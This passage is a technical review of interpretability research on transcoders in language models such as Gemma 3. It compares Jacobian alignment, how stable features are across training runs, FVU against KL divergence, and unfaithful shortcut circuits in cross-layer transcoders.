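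In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3. The neuron features alone had the same alignment, and the remaining features alone had an alignment of about 0.05. Results were similar in other late layers and other sizes of Gemma 3. In a separate table in the paper, two public transcoders for layer 22 have alignments of 0.20 and 0.30. The value therefore depends on the transcoder and the measurement, but all of these alignments are low.

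This test favors neurons, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron, and anything that resembles a neuron resembles one of those terms. Olah also warns against aiming for a perfect match. If a concept is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian should contain one strong direction for the concept and nine weak ones for other things those neurons help to represent, and a good transcoder ought to ignore the weak ones.

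That explains why alignment might fall well short of 1, but not why the non-neuron features contribute so little. A feature for the concept should still line up with the strong direction. If many of the non-neuron features represented concepts that the layer computes from several neurons, together they should score much higher than 0.05.

### Training a transcoder to match the Jacobian

Olah proposes adding the mismatch to the training loss, a method called Jacobian matching. The penalty is the squared difference between the two matrices, $\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\|_F^2$. Computing both matrices in full for every token would be extremely expensive, so the training multiplies them by a random vector $v$ and penalises the difference between the results:

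$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\,v - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\,v\|^2.$$

Averaged over many random vectors, this is proportional to the full penalty, and ordinary backpropagation can compute it cheaply.

In the absolute-value example, the penalty removed the memorised feature, though the features for the three affected coordinates remained slightly distorted. Olah also found that transcoders got around the sparsity penalty by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty, but they still change the Jacobian. A sparsity penalty closer to a plain count of active features reduced the problem. Olah didn't report tests on a language model, where superposition may make a perfect match undesirable.

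Shabalin and Piotrowski instead tried keeping the transcoder close to the neurons. In one version, each feature is assigned to one neuron and can fire only when that neuron is among the most active. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, this raised FVU from 0.195 to 0.221 and lowered the KL divergence slightly, from 1.29 to 1.15. But Jacobian alignment rose only from 0.225 to 0.230, so tying features to neurons did not by itself make the transcoder respond much more like the layer.

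### Training the same transcoder twice

If transcoder features match what the layer computes, two training runs that differ only in their random starting point should find the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders with 64 active features on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run had a feature whose encoder and decoder each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

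| Features in the dictionary | Recurring | Neuron features | Both | Activations from recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Most recurring features are neuron features, except in the widest dictionary, where just under half are. Making the dictionary about 30 times wider added only about 12,000 recurring features, bringing the total to 22,000. That is close to 20,480, the number of neurons if each is counted once per sign. At every width, at least 70 percent of the activations came from features that the other run didn't reproduce, so someone who retrained the transcoder would find mostly different features active on the same text.

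Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained two SAEs on the MLP output of the same layer, each with 262,144 features. Only 4.8 percent of the features recurred, compared with about 8 percent for transcoders of that size, and most of the recurring features again matched neurons. This comparison covers a single layer with two runs per method, but it gives no reason to prefer SAEs for stability.

In JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features, by contrast, about 67,000 features recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 appeared in both runs without matching any neuron. The paper does not explain these features, and they weaken its claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer. They could be real combinations of neurons, or they could reflect the training text, since Olah's memorised feature comes from a repeated input and would presumably appear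 in every run.

Random initialization explains some of the instability, because it partly determines the encoder directions of many features. In TopK transcoders with 262,000 features, the encoder directions of neuron features ended up nearly perpendicular to their initial values. For the other features, the median cosine between initial and final directions was 0.48, whereas two unrelated directions in this space would typically have a cosine of around 0.02. Many of these features had cosines above 0.8, so training had barely turned them.

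This also depends on how the transcoder is trained. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the features that still fired had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched neurons. The TopK runs were also fairly short, at about 490 million tokens compared with 8 billion for the skip transcoder in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, so longer training might have moved more features.

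Shabalin and Piotrowski then started the encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones. The share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent. With 32 active features, FVU rose only from 0.195 to 0.209. Two very different sets of encoder directions thus predicted the layer's output almost equally well, so the reconstruction loss does little to identify the right set.

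### Accurate outputs and preserved behaviour

FVU doesn't measure how much an error affects the rest of the model. Suppose one replacement is off by 3 in a direction that later layers don't use, and another is off by 1 in a direction that determines the next token. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, but only the second error changes the model's prediction. The second replacement would therefore have the lower FVU but the higher KL divergence.

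Transcoders and thresholded neurons differ in this way. On Gemma 3 4B, simply keeping the most active neurons works badly, with an FVU above 1 and a high KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore multiplied the combined output of the remaining neurons in each layer by a trained matrix:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{recon}} \sum_{i \in \mathrm{top}\,k} a_i\,v_i + b.$$

With this correction, the neurons' KL divergence fell below that of transcoders with similar sparsity, though their FVU stayed higher. Neurons also had lower KL divergence than transcoders in the other models they tested. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but doesn't matter to the model's behaviour.

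However, the comparison favours the neurons, because the matrix was trained on a combination of FVU and KL divergence, while the transcoders were trained only to reconstruct each layer's output. Transcoders given the same kind of correction, or fine-tuned on KL as McDougall and colleagues did, might perform as well. The matrix also changes each neuron's output direction from $v_i$ to $W_{\mathrm{recon}}\,v_i$, so the corrected units activate on the same inputs as the neurons but no longer have exactly the same effects.

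FVU and KL divergence can disagree for transcoders as well as for neurons. Two transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B had FVUs of 0.166 and 0.156, but the second had six times the KL divergence of the first. Their FVUs are not strictly comparable, because one transcoder predicts the layer's output before the final rescaling and the other predicts it afterwards. Still, someone choosing between them by FVU would probably pick the one that distorts the model more.

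A low KL divergence doesn't establish faithfulness either, because a replacement can preserve the model's predictions while computing something different from the layer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a stricter check, which replaces all the MLP layers at once and gives each transcoder either the original residual stream or the stream altered by earlier replacements. Transcoders that computed exactly what the layers compute would perform similarly in both cases. The paper's own method splits a model's weights into parts instead of training a dictionary on its activations. It achieved a better trade-off than single-layer and cross-layer transcoders on all three of the paper's sparsity measures, though it was trained on KL divergence and the transcoders were trained on squared error.

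### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to depart from the model, because its early features can write directly to later layers. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer model by hand to see whether such a transcoder would keep an intermediate step. The model takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer computes

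$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

and its second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without activating a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table on the inputs and wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for the two layers kept the intermediate step.

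The difference matters when someone edits the model. If $a = c = 1$ and $b = d = -1$, then $e = g = 1$ and $i = 1$. Erasing $e$ between the layers gives $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$. The cross-layer transcoder computes $i$ directly from the inputs, so it predicts that erasing $e$ changes nothing.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder directions. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$. Nine separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, would have a total length of 9. Once an early feature is active, using it to write to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than using separate features, whether the model maintains one concept across those layers or computes something new in between.

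Lange and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in language models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while single-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from the first two layers when they used a cross-layer transcoder, whereas the contribution built up steadily through the model when they used single-layer ones. But in the Cross-Layer TopK transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B, the middle layers had more active features than most other layers.

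Single-layer and cross-layer transcoders can give very different explanations of the same output. For example, Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and correctly continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The single-layer transcoders have features for words about selling and features for lists of present-tense verbs, which together produce the answer. The verb features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder has no equivalent features, and its graph runs almost directly from the words of the licence to the answer, as if the model had simply looked it up.

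The steering results support the single-layer account, since general grammar features affect this prediction. But Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit, and that the intermediate step might be an artifact of the single-layer transcoders. The two dictionaries also came from different research groups and were trained with different recipes.

They suggest penalizing each layer's decoder separately, so that a feature writing to nine layers is penalized as much as nine features, or letting a feature write only to the next few layers. They had tested neither. A reader who had tried the separate penalty on Qwen 3 commented on the original post that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

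Another reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still be different methods. Lange's stricter standard applies to anyone who edits intermediate steps, because an edit can make two methods give different results even if they agree on every input when unedited.

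Shabalin and Piotrowski report preliminary evidence from two public cross-layer transcoders that the more of its output a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the idea that long-range features are shortcuts, but a concept that several layers actually compute together might not resemble a single neuron either.

### Limits of the neuron comparison

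The neuron-feature results are also limited. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied mainly English text and models before chat training. They measured faithfulness only through responses to small changes, not larger interventions, and didn't test how features might work together across several tokens. Their definition relies on weights, so it can miss a match when part of a feature's direction is left over from its random initialization.

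They advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons. A narrow transcoder may use most of its capacity on imperfect copies of neurons that a researcher could read directly. The transcoder that Ye and colleagues tested is too narrow by this rule, with 16,384 features for 9,216 neurons. The widest Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for Gemma 3 4B have about 26 features per neuron, well above the minimum.

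For mixture-of-experts models, the advice amounts to not using transcoders. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so a transcoder for it would need more than half a million features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one on such a layer, its features matched only 25.6 percent of the neurons, or 44.0 percent when training started from neuron directions. They recommend that researchers who train transcoders compare them with the 64 or so most active neurons, counted by sign, and concentrate on features that recur across runs.

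### Whether the two October 2026 papers conflict

*Sparse Transformer* concludes that transcoders recover a layer's units much better than SAEs do. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that most transcoder features have no stable connection to the layer. These findings are largely compatible because they answer different questions.

The similarity score in *Sparse Transformer* measures whether the dictionary contains each true neuron, so adding 100,000 invented features couldn't lower it. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders for Gemma 3 4B also do well by this standard. With 256,000 features, 93 percent of the neurons in layer 22 had a feature with a similar decoder direction. The disagreement is about the rest of the dictionary, and *Sparse Transformer* provides little evidence about that because its transcoder had only as many features as the layer had neurons.

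Both papers also found that a replacement can reproduce a layer's outputs accurately without recovering the layer's own components. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a copy of a Gemma MLP layer, with the same design and number of neurons, to reproduce the original's outputs. The copy reached an FVU of 0.023, but only 72.6 percent of the original neurons had a close match in it. This mismatch is therefore not specific to sparse dictionaries.

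The neurons in the Sparse Transformer are a good standard for judging features because they are sparse and readable. In an ordinary model, the neurons may themselves be mixtures. *Sparse Transformer* demonstrates this by compressing its 8,192-neuron layer into an ordinary one with 1,024 neurons. Each neuron in the smaller layer drew mainly on about 150 of the original units, often with unrelated meanings. A dictionary that recovered those units from the smaller layer would be correct, even though most of its features would not match any of that layer's neurons.

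A missing neuron match is therefore weak evidence against a feature. Low Jacobian alignment and failure to recur across runs are stronger evidence, because a correct feature should align and recur even if the layer spreads it over many neurons. Most non-neuron features in the TopK transcoders fail to recur, but tens of thousands recur in JumpReLU transcoders, and it is unclear whether those are correct. Researchers could study this by training wide transcoders on the compressed layer and checking whether the recurring features are the 8,192 original units.
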